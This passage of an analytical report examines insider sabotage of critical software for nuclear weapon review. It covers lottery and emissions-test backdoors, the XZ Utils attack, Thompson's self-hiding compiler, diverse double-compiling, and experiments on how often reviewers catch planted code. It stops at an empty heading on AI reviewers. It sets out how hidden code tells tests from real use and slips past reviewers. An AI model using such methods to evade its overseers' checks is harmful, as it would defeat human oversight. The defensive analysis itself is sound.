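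The target was a parts database. Such a database does not carry critical signals, and the Air Force's strictest review would probably not cover it. An insider who wants to do expensive damage but has no interest in launching a weapon can choose software that is reviewed less strictly.

### Eddie Tipton: a number generator that passed certification

Eddie Tipton worked in information security at the Multi-State Lottery Association in Iowa and later became its information security director. He also wrote the software that several state lotteries used to draw random numbers, and he hid a backdoor in it triggered by the date and time. On three dates a year, if the date fell on one of two weekdays and the draw took place after a set hour in the evening, the generator chose from a short list of combinations that Tipton could work out in advance. Otherwise it worked properly. Between 2005 and 2011,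 he and his associates won or tried to claim prizes in five states.

An outside company, Gaming Laboratories International, had certified the generator, but testing its output would have been very unlikely to reveal this backdoor. Each of the three dates had a two-in-seven chance of falling on the right weekday, so there were on average 0.86 suitable days a year, or about one day in 425. A tester who chose one of those days would still have needed to run the generator in the evening. Even then, a single set of numbers from the short list would have looked random, so the tester would have had to repeat the draw many times under the same conditions to notice that the same combinations kept coming up.

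Reading the source code should have been much more effective, because a random number generator has no good reason to behave differently on particular dates. But the certified copy may not have contained the backdoor. News reports in 2016 said that the code was added after a security firm had audited the machine. If so, the laboratory could not have found it by reading the certified code, and the useful control would have been to compare the machine's software bit for bit with the certified version before each draw. If the certified copy did contain the backdoor, the laboratory needed reviewers who were looking for sabotage rather than only for honest mistakes.

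The case came to light through a winning ticket worth $16.5 million, which Tipton bought in Iowa in December 2010 although his job barred him from playing. Nobody claimed the prize until almost a year later, when a lawyer tried to collect it for a trust that would not identify the buyer. Investigators eventually released video from the shop, and people who knew Tipton recognized him. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2015, before investigators recovered the backdoor from a machine used in Wisconsin. He pleaded guilty in 2017, and a judge sentenced him to up to 25 years in prison.

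The same man wrote the generator, worked in the office responsible for security, and had access to the machines, which was a basic failure of separation of duties. The nuclear rules would divide those jobs among at least two organizations.

### Volkswagen: when the organization hides the function

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with engine software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and weakened them on the road. The US Environmental Protection Agency found that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

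The cars passed their certification tests because the hidden function was designed around those tests. Regulators drove each model through a fixed, published routine in a laboratory, so more tests of the same kind would have produced more passes. Any review that runs software on a simulator faces the same risk. If a program can tell the simulator from the real system, its behaviour on the simulator is poor evidence of what it will do in service.

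Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation had commissioned the work expecting to show that American diesels were clean. The researchers reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen exceeded the limit by 15 to 35 times. The company blamed technical problems and offered a software update. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators kept testing and refused to approve the next year's models.

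Most controls on individuals would have achieved little here. In its 2017 plea agreement with the US Justice Department, Volkswagen accepted an account in which supervisors approved the software and continued with it after some engineers objected. A two-person rule does not help if both people are following the same instructions. Screening for debts and dishonesty would have been unlikely to flag engineers who were doing what their managers wanted. Internal reviewers would have answered to the same company.

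Reviewers from outside the company, with access to the source code and no stake in the cars' approval, would have had a much better chance of exposing the hidden code. So would a channel that took an engineer's suspicion straight to the regulator. The nuclear rules provide both, but the direct reporting rule binds only the reviewers. The paragraph containing that rule has no equivalent instruction for a developer who notices something wrong.

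Organizational deception is perhaps less likely in nuclear weapons work, because a contractor has little to gain from a secret way to launch a missile. The contractor could still have reasons to hide a function that makes a failing component pass its acceptance tests. That would be closer to what Volkswagen did, and it could leave a weapon with a safety device that does not work.

### XZ Utils: a release that differed from its source

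Many versions of the Linux operating system include XZ Utils, a free set of data compression programs. One volunteer had maintained it for years. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful improvements, and over about two years gained the authority to publish new versions. In February and March 2024 this person released two versions with a backdoor. On some Linux systems, the backdoor let anyone with a particular secret key run commands through the remote login service.

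The project's source code was public, but the package that Jia Tan released contained extra build instructions. These extracted hidden code from files that appeared to be test data and added it to the finished program. Someone who read only the public source would not have seen the instructions. Such packages often contain a few automatically generated files that the public source lacks, so a difference was not suspicious in itself.

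An independent rebuild helps only if it starts from the source that the reviewers read. If S is the public source, S′ is the source in the released package, and C is the compiler along with the other build tools, the delivered program was

D = C(S′), while C(S) ≠ D.

A reviewer who rebuilt the program from the released package would have obtained a perfect match, backdoor included, while rebuilding it from the public source would have revealed a mismatch that the reviewer had to explain. The test files were also a weak point because people rarely try to read compressed data. The Air Force manual counts data files and scripts as software, so a team that followed it closely would have had to account for both.

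Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor in March 2024, after Linux distributors had packaged the new versions for testing but before it had reached most of their stable releases. He had noticed that remote logins on his test system were taking about half a second longer than before, and he traced the delay to the compression library in XZ Utils, which he had not been reviewing.

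The trigger also used a public key stored in the program rather than a secret value. The key could verify that a command came from the attacker but could not be used to create one, so reviewers who found the backdoor could see what it did but could not activate it as the attacker would. Random testing had no realistic chance of activating it, because a test would have had to produce a valid cryptographic signature by luck.

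Background checks would have blocked the simplest version of this attack. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, or whether the name belonged to one person or a group. The contributor's conduct gave others good reason to trust them for as long as the attack required. A nuclear contractor would have required a real name and a personal history, although a patient intelligence service might be able to supply someone with both.

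### Davis Lu: when removing the insider is the trigger

A more recent court case involves a different kind of trigger. Davis Lu was a software developer at the power management company Eaton, where a 2018 reorganization reduced his responsibilities and access. According to the US Justice Department, he planted code that crashed the company's servers, along with a "kill switch" that checked whether his account was still active. When Eaton disabled the account in September 2019, the switch locked out thousands of users around the world. A jury convicted him in March 2025, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison that August.

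In this case, disabling the departing developer's account, normally a sensible precaution, triggered the attack. The same could happen after a reliability program suspends someone from nuclear duties, because any code they have written stays in place. An organization that removes a developer for cause should therefore review their work again, preferably before disabling anything the code might be monitoring.

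A reviewer who read the kill switch would have had a good chance of recognizing it, since business software has no obvious reason to depend on whether one employee still has an account. The Justice Department's public account does not describe any independent review before the code ran.

### What separation of duties assumes

The case for a second person is partly arithmetic. If one employee in a thousand would commit sabotage, and a team consists of two people chosen independently, the chance that both are willing is

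1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in a million.

That figure assumes that the two people become saboteurs independently. Suppose instead that the first saboteur can recruit a partner one time in ten, by persuasion, bribery or rank. The chance that both are saboteurs becomes 1/1,000 × 1/10, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher. At Volkswagen, recruitment relied mostly on rank. Adding a third or fourth person helps only if the same manager cannot recruit them all, so the distance between the developers' and reviewers' chains of command matters more than the number of signatures.

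Separation of duties also requires that different people hold the separate roles. Before Jia Tan gained control of XZ Utils, several accounts complained that its maintainer was too slow and urged him to accept help. Investigators suspect that these accounts were part of the same operation, so one attacker with several email addresses may have created the appearance of agreement among users.

A developer working alone can hide a function well enough that an honest reviewer approves the code. Separation of duties ensures that a second person looks at the code, but whether that person finds the hidden function depends on skill. Experimenters can measure this skill by planting hidden functions and counting how often reviewers find them.

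The known cases are a poor guide to how often hidden functions escape notice, because they include only the ones that somebody noticed. If half of all such functions are eventually found, five known cases suggest about five unknown ones. If only one in twenty is found, they suggest about 95. Nobody knows the true fraction. Functions with visible effects are also more likely to be found. Tipton had to buy tickets to profit from his backdoor, which put him on a shop's security camera, Volkswagen's cars polluted every day, and the XZ Utils code slowed down logins. A backdoor in a nuclear weapon could lie unused for decades without producing any such evidence.

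## A demonstration: the compiler that hides its own backdoor

In each of the insider cases, a reviewer with enough access could have found the hidden function in a file that a person had written. But a compiler can insert a hidden function that appears in no such file. Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, explained this in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). He built the attack into the C compiler that Unix programmers used.

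### How the attack works

Thompson's explanation has three stages. It starts with a puzzle: write a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. A program cannot do this just by containing its own text in quotation marks, because the quoted text would have to contain itself too, and so on forever. The solution is to use one piece of text twice, as in this instruction:

> Write the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks. "Write the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks."

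Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole line again. A self-reproducing program similarly outputs its own source code, and Thompson pointed out that such a program can include any amount of extra material, which it copies along with the rest.

The second stage depends on the C compiler being written in C. Programmers compile each new version with the previous one, so a fact can pass from version to version without appearing in the source. In C, for example, `\n` stands for the character that starts a new line. The compiler's source handles it with a rule equivalent to "for `\n`, produce `\n`". This circular-looking rule works because the previous compiler already has the character's number in its object code and copies it into the new compiler.

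A programmer has to supply the number once. Thompson's example is `\v`, the vertical tab, which an existing compiler does not recognize. The programmer writes its number, 11, into the compiler's source, compiles that, and installs the result. The programmer can then replace the 11 with `\v` and compile again. Every later compiler will contain the number, although it no longer appears in the source.

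In the third stage, Thompson used the same method to pass on a backdoor. He added code to the compiler that recognized the Unix login program and altered it during compilation, so that it accepted his password as well as the user's. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this code, so he added a second piece that recognized the compiler's source and used the self-reproducing trick to insert both pieces again. He compiled this version once, installed it, and deleted both pieces from the source. The source code of the login program and the compiler was now clean, but every newly compiled copy of either program contained the hidden code.

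### The Air Force evaluation behind it

Thompson credited the idea to an "Unknown Air Force Document" that he could no longer identify. It was Paul Karger and Roger Schell's 1974 security evaluation of Multics, an early time-sharing operating system. The Air Force was considering whether people with different security clearances could safely share one Multics machine.

Karger and Schell noted that a backdoor placed directly in object code is invisible to anyone who reads the source, but disappears when somebody recompiles the program. An attacker could prevent that by putting the backdoor in the compiler. Since the compiler was written in the language it compiled, the backdoor could also survive when somebody recompiled the compiler.

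They described this attack without building it. They did build a simpler backdoor in the Multics object code, which responded to a 72-bit password, and they reset the dates on the altered files to hide the change. They estimated that the compiler version would cost perhaps five times as much as the attacks they had carried out, and thought that even several hundred times as much would be a nominal sum for a foreign agent. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell called the demonstration of subversion "considerably more important" than any of the individual flaws they had found.

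Thompson's version was real, though people wondered for decades whether it was. One of them was Garcia (2023), whose *trusting trust code* replies to an announcement by the programmer Russ Cox that Thompson had mailed him the original code, which Cox had then annotated and posted. Readers can now run the attack in a simulator.

*David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* gives the fullest account of what happened at Bell Labs, where Thompson worked. In it, Wheeler, a computer scientist, corrects his earlier belief that nobody noticed anything. Thompson had got another Bell Labs group to use the compiler, but a bug made it one byte longer each time they recompiled it. The group noticed the growth and experimented until they broke the self-reproducing part. Thompson was not sure that they ever realized what they had found.

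A bit-for-bit comparison would have exposed that version immediately, because when the compiler compiled itself, the output was one byte longer than the compiler. The version that Cox posted does not have the bug, and Wheeler warns against assuming that future attackers will make such a mistake.

### Why reading and rebuilding both miss it

Suppose that S is the source code of a program that checks launch authorizations, and that reviewers have read every line and found nothing wrong. The developers compiled it with C\*, a compiler that recognizes this program and adds a backdoor, so the delivered program is

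D = C\*(S).

For their independent rebuild, the reviewers get their own copy of the compiler from the supplier, but the supplier's master copy was already corrupt, so they also receive C\*. Their rebuild produces C\*(S), which is bit-for-bit identical to D. The comparison succeeds even though both files contain the backdoor.

The reviewers could go further and ask for the compiler's source code, K. They read it, find nothing wrong, and compile it with the compiler they have. Because C\* recognizes its own source, the result is

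C\*(K) = C\*,

another perfect match. Compiler developers routinely run a similar test to find mistakes, and it is good at that. It cannot find this attack, because the corrupt compiler is checking itself.

The reviewers could disassemble D and read the result, but they have no reason to if the two files match. A disassembler can also be compromised. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, reports that Thompson's demonstration also altered the disassembler to hide the added instructions.

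One practical weakness of the attack is that the compiler has to recognize its target, and programmers keep changing both the target and the compiler. If the code that C\* looks for changes too much, C\* no longer inserts the backdoor. If C\* mistakes another program for its target, that program may misbehave and attract attention. Wheeler thinks this helps defenders less than one might expect, since an attacker can have C\* look for many narrow patterns and needs only some of them to keep working. Nuclear software is also easier to track than most commercial software because it changes slowly.

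Known attacks on programming tools have mostly been simpler than Thompson's. In 2015, developers who had downloaded a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's programming software, unknowingly built malicious code into more than 4,000 iPhone and iPad apps, by one security company's estimate. In an operation disclosed in 2019, attackers altered the programming tools of at least three gaming companies to use a tampered library. The Air Force's requirement that reviewers get their own tools from the original provider is a good defence against both attacks, because a reviewer with genuine tools would have built a different program from the same source and seen the mismatch.

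Wheeler also repeats a programmer's recollection of a compiler that a former graduate student had altered to reinfect itself and to add a password to the login program. This is one person's story on a question-and-answer site, so it is weak evidence that anyone has used the full attack maliciously. The lack of confirmed cases is not very reassuring, because a successful attack would be hard to discover.

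### Diverse double-compiling

The rebuild fails because the reviewers have only the suspect compiler to check it with. Henry Spencer, a programmer, suggested using a second, unrelated compiler in 1998. Wheeler developed Spencer's few sentences into a complete method, diverse double-compiling, and proved that it works under stated assumptions.

Wheeler's method uses a second compiler in a way that ends with comparing two files that should be identical. Compiling the weapon program with both compilers and comparing the results would not work, because the results would normally differ even if neither compiler had a backdoor. Deciding whether two different pieces of object code do the same thing is extremely difficult, and no program can do it in every case.

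Let A be the object code of the compiler under test, K its source code, and T the second compiler. In the simplest case, where the supplier built A by having the compiler compile itself, the reviewers:

1. Compile K with A and check that the result is A. If it is not, they do not yet know exactly how the supplier built the compiler, and the later comparison will fail too.
2. Compile K with T, which gives a new compiler, A₁ = T(K).
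3. Compile K again, this time with A₁, which gives A₂ = A₁(K).
4. Compare A₂ with A, bit for bit.

A₁ will differ from A because T generated its instructions, but both should behave as K specifies. Wheeler compares this to compiling a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2 with two different C compilers. The object code differs, but both versions print 4. Here the program is itself a compiler, so its output when given K is another compiler. If A has not been tampered with, A and A₁ must therefore produce the same object code from K, and A₂ will equal A.

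If A contains Thompson's attack, the hidden code cannot get into A₂, because it is not in K and the suspect compiler was not used to make A₁ or A₂. A and A₂ therefore differ, and the comparison fails.

The method depends on several assumptions:

- T has no hidden function that would affect this particular job. It can be slow, full of unrelated faults or even malicious in other ways.
- T can compile K and gives every construct in it the meaning that K's authors relied on.
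- The compiler that K describes is deterministic, so that it always produces the same output from the same input.
- The reviewers have the genuine A and K, and can trust the computers they use and the program that compares the files.

If the supplier used a different "parent" compiler to build A, the reviewers also need the parent's source code. In step 2 they compile the parent's source instead of K, and in step 3 they use the result to compile K. They must read both sources, because the supplier could put an attack in the parent's source and leave it out of K. The comparison would still succeed, since the second compiler would correctly compile the malicious source.

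Wheeler used an automated theorem prover to prove that if A₂ and A are identical and the assumptions hold, A corresponds exactly to its source code. He also used it to prove that an honest compiler will always pass in normal conditions. A failure therefore means that some assumption was false, but it need not mean sabotage, and finding the cause can take a long time.

### What happened when Wheeler tried it

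Wheeler tested diverse double-compiling on two small Lisp compilers that another researcher had written to demonstrate Thompson's attack. The corrupt one compiled ordinary programs correctly and passed the usual self-compilation test, but it failed Wheeler's test, which the clean one passed. The differences between the files also showed what was wrong, because they included references to a login program, which a compiler has no reason to look for.

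The largest test used GCC, the compiler that most versions of Linux depend on. Wheeler's second compiler was Intel's icc 11.0, which came from a different organization under a different licence. The first attempts failed for reasons unrelated to sabotage. For example, the finished compiler contained the name of the folder it was built in, so both builds had to use the same folder name. The hardest fault to find was in GCC's build instructions. According to these instructions, the last stage rebuilt everything, but they left out one library, so the finished compiler contained code from two different compilers. After Wheeler corrected this, the results were identical in every bit.

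This is strong evidence that the method works on a large industrial compiler, but not that the copies of GCC in general use were clean, because Wheeler tested a copy of GCC 3.0.4 that he built himself. He had wanted to test the copy that came with Fedora, a version of Linux, but its makers had not recorded enough detail to reproduce it. Three newer versions of GCC were unsuitable because icc could not easily compile them.

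In an experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written independently to one specification failed on the same inputs more often than would be expected by chance. Wheeler accepts that two compilers might likewise contain the same honest mistake. But he argues that a self-reproducing attack takes clever, deliberate work, so two compilers are extremely unlikely to contain the same one unless a saboteur has tampered with both.

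That saboteur has a difficult task, because the reviewers choose the second compiler, and they can choose it after the attack, use several, or write a private one. To be safe, the attacker would have to corrupt every compiler the reviewers might pick, and each would have to add exactly the same code to A₂. The defender needs only one uncorrupted compiler, which reverses the usual situation in security, where the attacker needs only one weak point. Using a second compiler also provides better independence than adding another signature to an approval, because a manager who can pressure each signatory can't influence a compiler that came from an unrelated company years ago.

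A match still doesn't show that the source code is harmless. Wheeler gives the example of Microsoft's Visual Studio 2015, which for a time quietly added data-reporting calls to the programs it compiled. If a supplier writes such a feature into the compiler's source, the object code will still match. The reviewers have to read the source to find it, and a modern compiler is far larger than most weapon programs.

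### Reproducible builds and very small seeds

All of these comparisons need reproducible builds, meaning that anyone using the same source, tools and instructions gets exactly the same object code. Besides the stray dates and folder names already mentioned, a common obstacle is a build that processes files in a different order each time. This requirement is much harder to meet for a neural network, where training takes the place of the build.

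Reproducible builds are useful even without a second compiler. In the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020, malware on a software company's build system inserted a backdoor into a product used by many government agencies. The backdoor was not in the company's stored source code, so an outside party who could rebuild the product from that code on a clean system would have seen that the delivered program was different. The XZ Utils case showed that such a rebuild also has to start from the source that people read.

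Large projects have shown that this is practical. By 2017 the volunteers behind Debian, a widely used version of Linux, could rebuild more than 90 percent of its packages bit for bit in tests. Wheeler notes that the entire image of Tails, a privacy-focused operating system, is reproducible. A weapon program should be easier to reproduce than either, because it is smaller and one organization controls the whole build.

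But a reproducible build with a corrupt compiler reproduces the corruption. One response is bootstrapping, which means building a compiler up from a "seed" of object code small enough for a person to check by hand, instead of relying on an existing compiler. The seed can do little more than turn typed digits into machine instructions. Programmers use it to build a slightly more capable tool, use that to build a simple compiler, and continue until they have a modern one, working at each step from source code that people can read.

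In April 2023 the GNU Guix project, which makes another version of Linux, announced that it could build more than 22,000 packages in this way from a seed of 357 bytes. The build also relied on a working Linux kernel and a program of about 25 megabytes that managed the steps. Both were already compiled, and either could in theory interfere. Later work has tried other starting points. The most recent example on Wheeler's page, Laurent Huberdeau's *A Fully Reproducible C Toolchain Rooted on POSIX Shell* (2026), starts from the command language found on nearly every Unix-like system.

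People can combine the two approaches. GNU Mes, a small C compiler, is one of the tools in the Guix chain. Its developers checked it with diverse double-compiling on three versions of Linux, each with a different major version of GCC, and got identical results every time. Wheeler welcomes this as the first publicly acknowledged use of his method by others, but points out that three versions of GCC are not very diverse. An attack that had been in GCC for long enough could be in all three. The developers later repeated the test with an unrelated compiler, although few details are available.

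### The Air Force's answer

The Department of the Air Force manual, by contrast, does not require compilers to be certified. Tools should be mature and come from a reputable supplier, and the safety branch can disqualify some of them based on threat information. The one firm rule is that developers must acquire their compilers in a way that prevents anyone from deliberately inserting malicious code into a nuclear weapon system. The manual suggests "blind buys", purchases in which neither the tool's maker nor a malicious outsider can recognize what the tool is for.

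This is sensible protection against an attacker who wants to tamper with one copy. A supplier's employee who knew that a certain disc was going to a missile program could alter only that disc. Discovery would be unlikely, because no other customer would have the altered version. If the order looks like any other, the attacker has to corrupt many customers' copies and risk that one of those customers notices.

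| Attack | Blind purchase | Rebuild with the reviewers' own copy | Diverse double-compiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the copy sold to the weapon's developers | Makes it much harder | Finds it, unless the reviewers' copy has the same change | Finds it |
| An insider alters the compiler after the developers install it | No effect | Finds it | Finds it |
| Someone corrupts every copy, leaving the compiler's source clean | No effect | Misses it | Finds it |
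| The supplier puts the attack in the compiler's source | No effect | Misses it | Misses it, but people can find it by reading |

Thompson's attack belongs in the third row. It worked no matter who bought the compiler, because the trigger was the source code of the login program. A compiler corrupted in the same way could go to thousands of customers, work correctly for nearly all of them, and sabotage only a particular weapon program. Neither blind purchase nor the rebuild protects against this.

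The attacker would still need to know what the weapon program looks like, and its source code is secret. This secrecy protects against a distant attacker, but much less against one with a partner among the developers, who could describe the code or make it easy to recognize. Separating developers from reviewers does not prevent this partnership, because the supplier belongs to neither group.

Purchases may also be hard to keep blind. Few customers want an Ada compiler for an unusual military processor, so the order itself may be revealing. A compiler can stay in use for decades, and the developers may need updates, licence renewals and help with faults in that time. The supplier could learn a great deal from a support request that includes a sample of code. The manual's rule covers how developers acquire the tool, but not these later contacts.

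The review also checks how compilers were acquired less strictly than it checks other things. The Department of the Air Force does not require the verification organization to check how the developers acquired their compilers if the developers' plan for managing supply chain risks covers those compilers. An insider who arranged a bad purchase might therefore face only the developers' own checks.

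Diverse double-compiling would fill much of the gap. It checks the existing compiler and leaves the certified program unchanged, so it avoids the new review that the manual requires when the compiler is changed. The biggest obstacle is that reviewers need the compiler's source code, which commercial suppliers rarely hand over. A customer who insisted on it would also stand out from ordinary buyers. Wheeler suggests that governments could require this access for any compiler used on critical software. If they required it for banking and power systems too, a request would not reveal that the compiler was for nuclear weapon software.

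Open source compilers avoid the problem of access, but a suitable second compiler may be hard to find. Finding one is probably easier for C, which has many independent compilers, than for Ada. GCC's Ada compiler is partly written in Ada, so the second compiler would have to compile that code too.

A mathematically verified compiler would be a good choice for the second compiler. Researchers have proved that CompCert, which compiles a large subset of C, preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. It might be too slow or limited for production, but the second compiler only has to do one job correctly. However, the proof covers CompCert's source code, which another tool still had to turn into object code.

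### The same problem in hardware

Thompson said he could have put his attack in any program that handles other programs, or in microcode, the built-in instructions that control how a processor carries out ordinary ones. Attacks at lower levels are harder to find, and he thought a well-made one in microcode would be "almost impossible to detect". A processor with such microcode could run a correctly compiled program and still do something else when a trigger arrived.

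Microcode is software, so reviewers could treat it as they treat a compiler if they had its source. Circuits are harder to check because an attacker at a factory can change a chip after its design is finished, and reading the design would not reveal the change. Wheeler cites A2, a backdoor that researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated in 2016. It needs as little as one extra logic gate, responds to an unlikely sequence of events, and could be added by a single factory employee.

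The Department of the Air Force recognizes this danger for custom chips. Its manual requires a check of logical equivalence and also calls for "more sophisticated" methods to make sure that nobody added logic after the manufacturer received the design, but it does not name those methods. Logical equivalence is also not quite the right test for A2, which relies on analog effects, such as a slow build-up of charge, that a logical description leaves out.

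Diverse double-compiling could in theory extend to chips, but it ends with a test for exact equality, and no two chips are exactly equal. Each has tiny natural defects, which an examiner has to tell apart from deliberate changes. Designers often do not know what should be on the chip either. According to Wheeler, they buy in parts whose details the owners keep secret, and manufacturers may adjust the layout without telling them. A result also applies only to the chip examined, so if the examination destroys that chip, the one that goes into the weapon has not been checked. In 2019 researchers in Switzerland and the United States described an X-ray method that might map a whole chip without damaging it, which would allow the examined chip to enter service.

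Wheeler considers a fully self-reproducing attack in hardware much less likely than one in software. A chip would have to detect, from the simple operations it performs, that someone was using it to design another chip, and then alter that design without causing visible faults. A saboteur with access to a factory has easier options, such as changing the target chip directly.

Reviewers can protect their own checks by running them on different kinds of computer, including old ones. A processor made before anyone wrote the weapon program is unlikely to contain a trigger for it. Reviewers cannot choose the processor in the weapon, which has to be the model the designers selected. They therefore depend on its manufacturer, on whatever physical inspection they can carry out, and on a system design that limits the harm one corrupt component can do.

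## Controlled tests: how often reviewers find planted code

Experimenters have run only a few public tests, most of them small, in which they plant a flaw in a program and count how many reviewers find it. The results depend heavily on how long the code is, whether the reviewers expect malice, and whether the flaw could pass for an accident.

### The Underhanded C Contest

Scott Craver, an engineering professor at Binghamton University, founded the Underhanded C Contest, in which entrants write C programs that look clear and trustworthy but secretly misbehave. In 2015 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce the danger from weapons of mass destruction, sponsored the contest and helped design the task.

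In the task's scenario, two countries have agreed to destroy warheads, and inspectors need to confirm that each warhead is real. They could check its gamma-ray spectrum, which records how much radiation it gives off at each energy, but the spectrum would also reveal design secrets. The countries therefore agree to use a program that compares the spectrum with a reference and displays only "yes" or "no". Entrants wrote the comparison code, which had to reject ordinary mismatches reliably but accept a fake under unusual conditions that the host country could create.

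*Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016) describes the scoring and the best of more than 40 entries. Short, readable programs earned more points, as did flaws that the programmer could plausibly explain as mistakes. Entrants put their explanations in a separate file so that the judges could first read the code without them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reviewed the results from an inspector's point of view. The contest shows how much a good programmer can hide in very little code, but it gives no detection rate because the judges knew that every entry contained a flaw.

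About a third of the entries relied on the same quirk of computer arithmetic. A calculation with no defined result, such as zero divided by zero, produces a special value called "not a number". If the program then checks whether this value is below a threshold, the result is always false. A program that rejects scores below the threshold and accepts everything else will therefore accept a warhead whose score is undefined. Few of these entries impressed the judges, partly because C programmers tend to notice a division with no check for zero. One entrant included a check but left out a single "&", so its warning never reached the part of the program that needed it.

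Linus Åkesson won with a 66-line program, which he describes in *Faking Fissile Material* (Åkesson, 2016). The program smooths the two spectra and compares their shapes with a standard formula. The flaw comes from a mismatch between two files. Both use the same name for a type of number, but in one file the name means an eight-byte number and in the other a four-byte number. When one file's code passes measurements to the other's, the receiving code misreads them. It ignores half of the spectrum and compresses the differences in the rest, so a large shortage of plutonium barely changes the score.

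Each file looks correct by itself, so a reviewer sees the problem only by comparing the two definitions. Programmers also confuse number formats by accident, so a developer caught with this flaw could pass it off as a mistake and quickly fix it. Statement coverage testing would not have helped, because the misreading happens in code that runs on every normal measurement. But a tool that compares definitions across files could have flagged the mismatch, even if no one suspected sabotage.

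Other entries used triggers outside the measurement, such as the computer's clock or the ownership of a log file. Inspection experts told the organizers that they could not completely rule out such tampering because of questions about who has physical custody of the machines. A reviewer therefore has to account for everything the program reads, including facts about the computer that seem unrelated to warheads.

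The Nuclear Threat Initiative's announcement of the winner, *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*, said that no standards existed for writing or reviewing arms control verification code. Inspectors at the time had no equivalent of the Air Force's manual for weapon software.

### Short programs and long ones

A graduate course in computer security at Rice University came much closer to a controlled test. Students worked in pairs on a simplified voting machine program of about 2,000 lines. Each pair spent two weeks adding hidden functions and then had one week to search two programs that other pairs had altered. The rules barred them from comparing these programs with the original, which would have exposed every change at once.

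Some pairs designed their code to escape notice during testing. One pair's code gave extra votes to a chosen party only on machines numbered above two, because the pair assumed that testers would set up no more than two machines. Another pair's code stayed inactive until voters had cast a certain number of ballots.

Two pairs searched each program. Both pairs found the hidden function about two times in three, and at least one pair found it in every program but one. Each pair therefore found it about five times in six. If the pairs' results were independent, both would succeed about 69 percent of the time and both would fail about 3 percent of the time. The actual results were close to this, so the second pair seems to have helped a great deal, although one class is a small sample. The function that both pairs missed was a start-up option that disconnected the voting machine from the console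 that approves voters. A similar function in a weapon system might block a safing command.

Dan Wallach, who helped create the exercise, says in *Hack-a-vote* (2008) that students find the changes "often, but not always", and that real voting software is much larger and more complex. One commercial system had more than 50,000 lines. At the students' pace of about 4,000 lines a week, a pair would have needed three months to read it once. An employee of a company that reviewed that system said malicious code in it would have a 99.9 percent chance of escaping notice. That figure was a guess, but malicious code is clearly harder to find in a longer program.

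A hidden function can be very small compared with the system around it. In a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *A Demonstration of the Subversion Threat*, Anderson (2002) added a backdoor to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, with eleven C statements among millions of lines of code. A single malformed network message activated the backdoor, which let a chosen user read or change any file, and a second message turned it off.

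Anderson tested no reviewers and made no real attempt to disguise the code, so his view that almost nobody outside the kernel's developers would notice it is a plausible judgement rather than a finding. He acknowledges that anyone looking at this particular change could find it, because the source shows the new statements and the two new global variables that connect them. The Air Force manual bans global variables, so the same code would stand out in a weapon program.

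*Subversion as a Threat in Information Warfare*, by Anderson, Irvine and Schell, describes demonstrations in the early 1970s in which a manufacturer searched a large system and could not find some of the planted code, even after learning that it was there and how it worked. This was only one manufacturer, but its staff had far more information than a reviewer normally gets.

### Reviewers who expect malice

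Reviewers miss many flaws that nobody has tried to disguise. In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to read the code of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. All were standard kinds, such as letting an attacker slip commands into a database request. No developer found all seven. More experienced developers did not necessarily do better, and those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

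Telling reviewers what to look for helps. In an online experiment, 146 participants, most of them software developers, reviewed some code and then reviewed it again after a warning about a vulnerability. Many who had missed the vulnerability the first time found it the second time. The experiment had no comparison group that repeated the review without a warning, so some of the improvement may have come from looking twice. Many participants still missed the vulnerability after the warning unless the code made it easy to picture an attack. This supports the Air Force's approach, in which reviewers start from what a saboteur would want the weapon to do.

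The computer scientists Ka-Ping Yee and David Wagner gave their reviewers an even more specific warning when they tested Pvote, a voting machine program that Yee had tried to make as easy to verify as possible. They planted a bug in it and told the reviewers that a particular region of 100 lines contained at least one bug. The reviewers were also told to treat Yee and Wagner as adversaries who might lie, although, to save time, the two promised to answer honestly any factual question that the reviewers could have checked independently. Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013) reproduces Wagner's invitation for the public to try the same task. The invitation gives these conditions but not the number of reviewers who succeeded.

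The Pvote test is a good model because the marked region is so short. The amount of code can't explain a missed bug, so the test mostly measures how well the bug is disguised. But reviewers in the test know that the 100 lines contain a bug, which gives them a reason to keep reading until they find it. Weapon reviewers don't have that certainty. They may spend a whole career on programs with no sabotage in them, and could reasonably conclude after a careful search that there is nothing to find.

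### Flaws that could pass for accidents

Some of the Rice students found altered code without working out what it was for. One pair of students had changed how the program decides whether two candidates are the same person. If one candidate's name began with another's full name, one of them would receive the votes of both and the other would disappear from the results. Reviewers noticed the change but not this effect, although a mistake in the planted code may have made it harder to analyse.

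Such a partial success would still be valuable for a weapon program, because a defect report should lead the developers to correct the code. But they might fix only the visible oddity and leave the harmful behaviour in place.

A saboteur who imitates ordinary mistakes also takes a risk, because programmers have many tools for catching them. These tools could flag a mismatched definition or an unguarded division whether or not it was deliberate. The saboteur can avoid them by disguising the hidden function as a legitimate feature, but then needs a convincing reason for the feature to exist. Such a reason is easier to find in a large commercial product than in a weapon program whose reviewers compare everything with a list of authorized functions.

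### AI systems as reviewers

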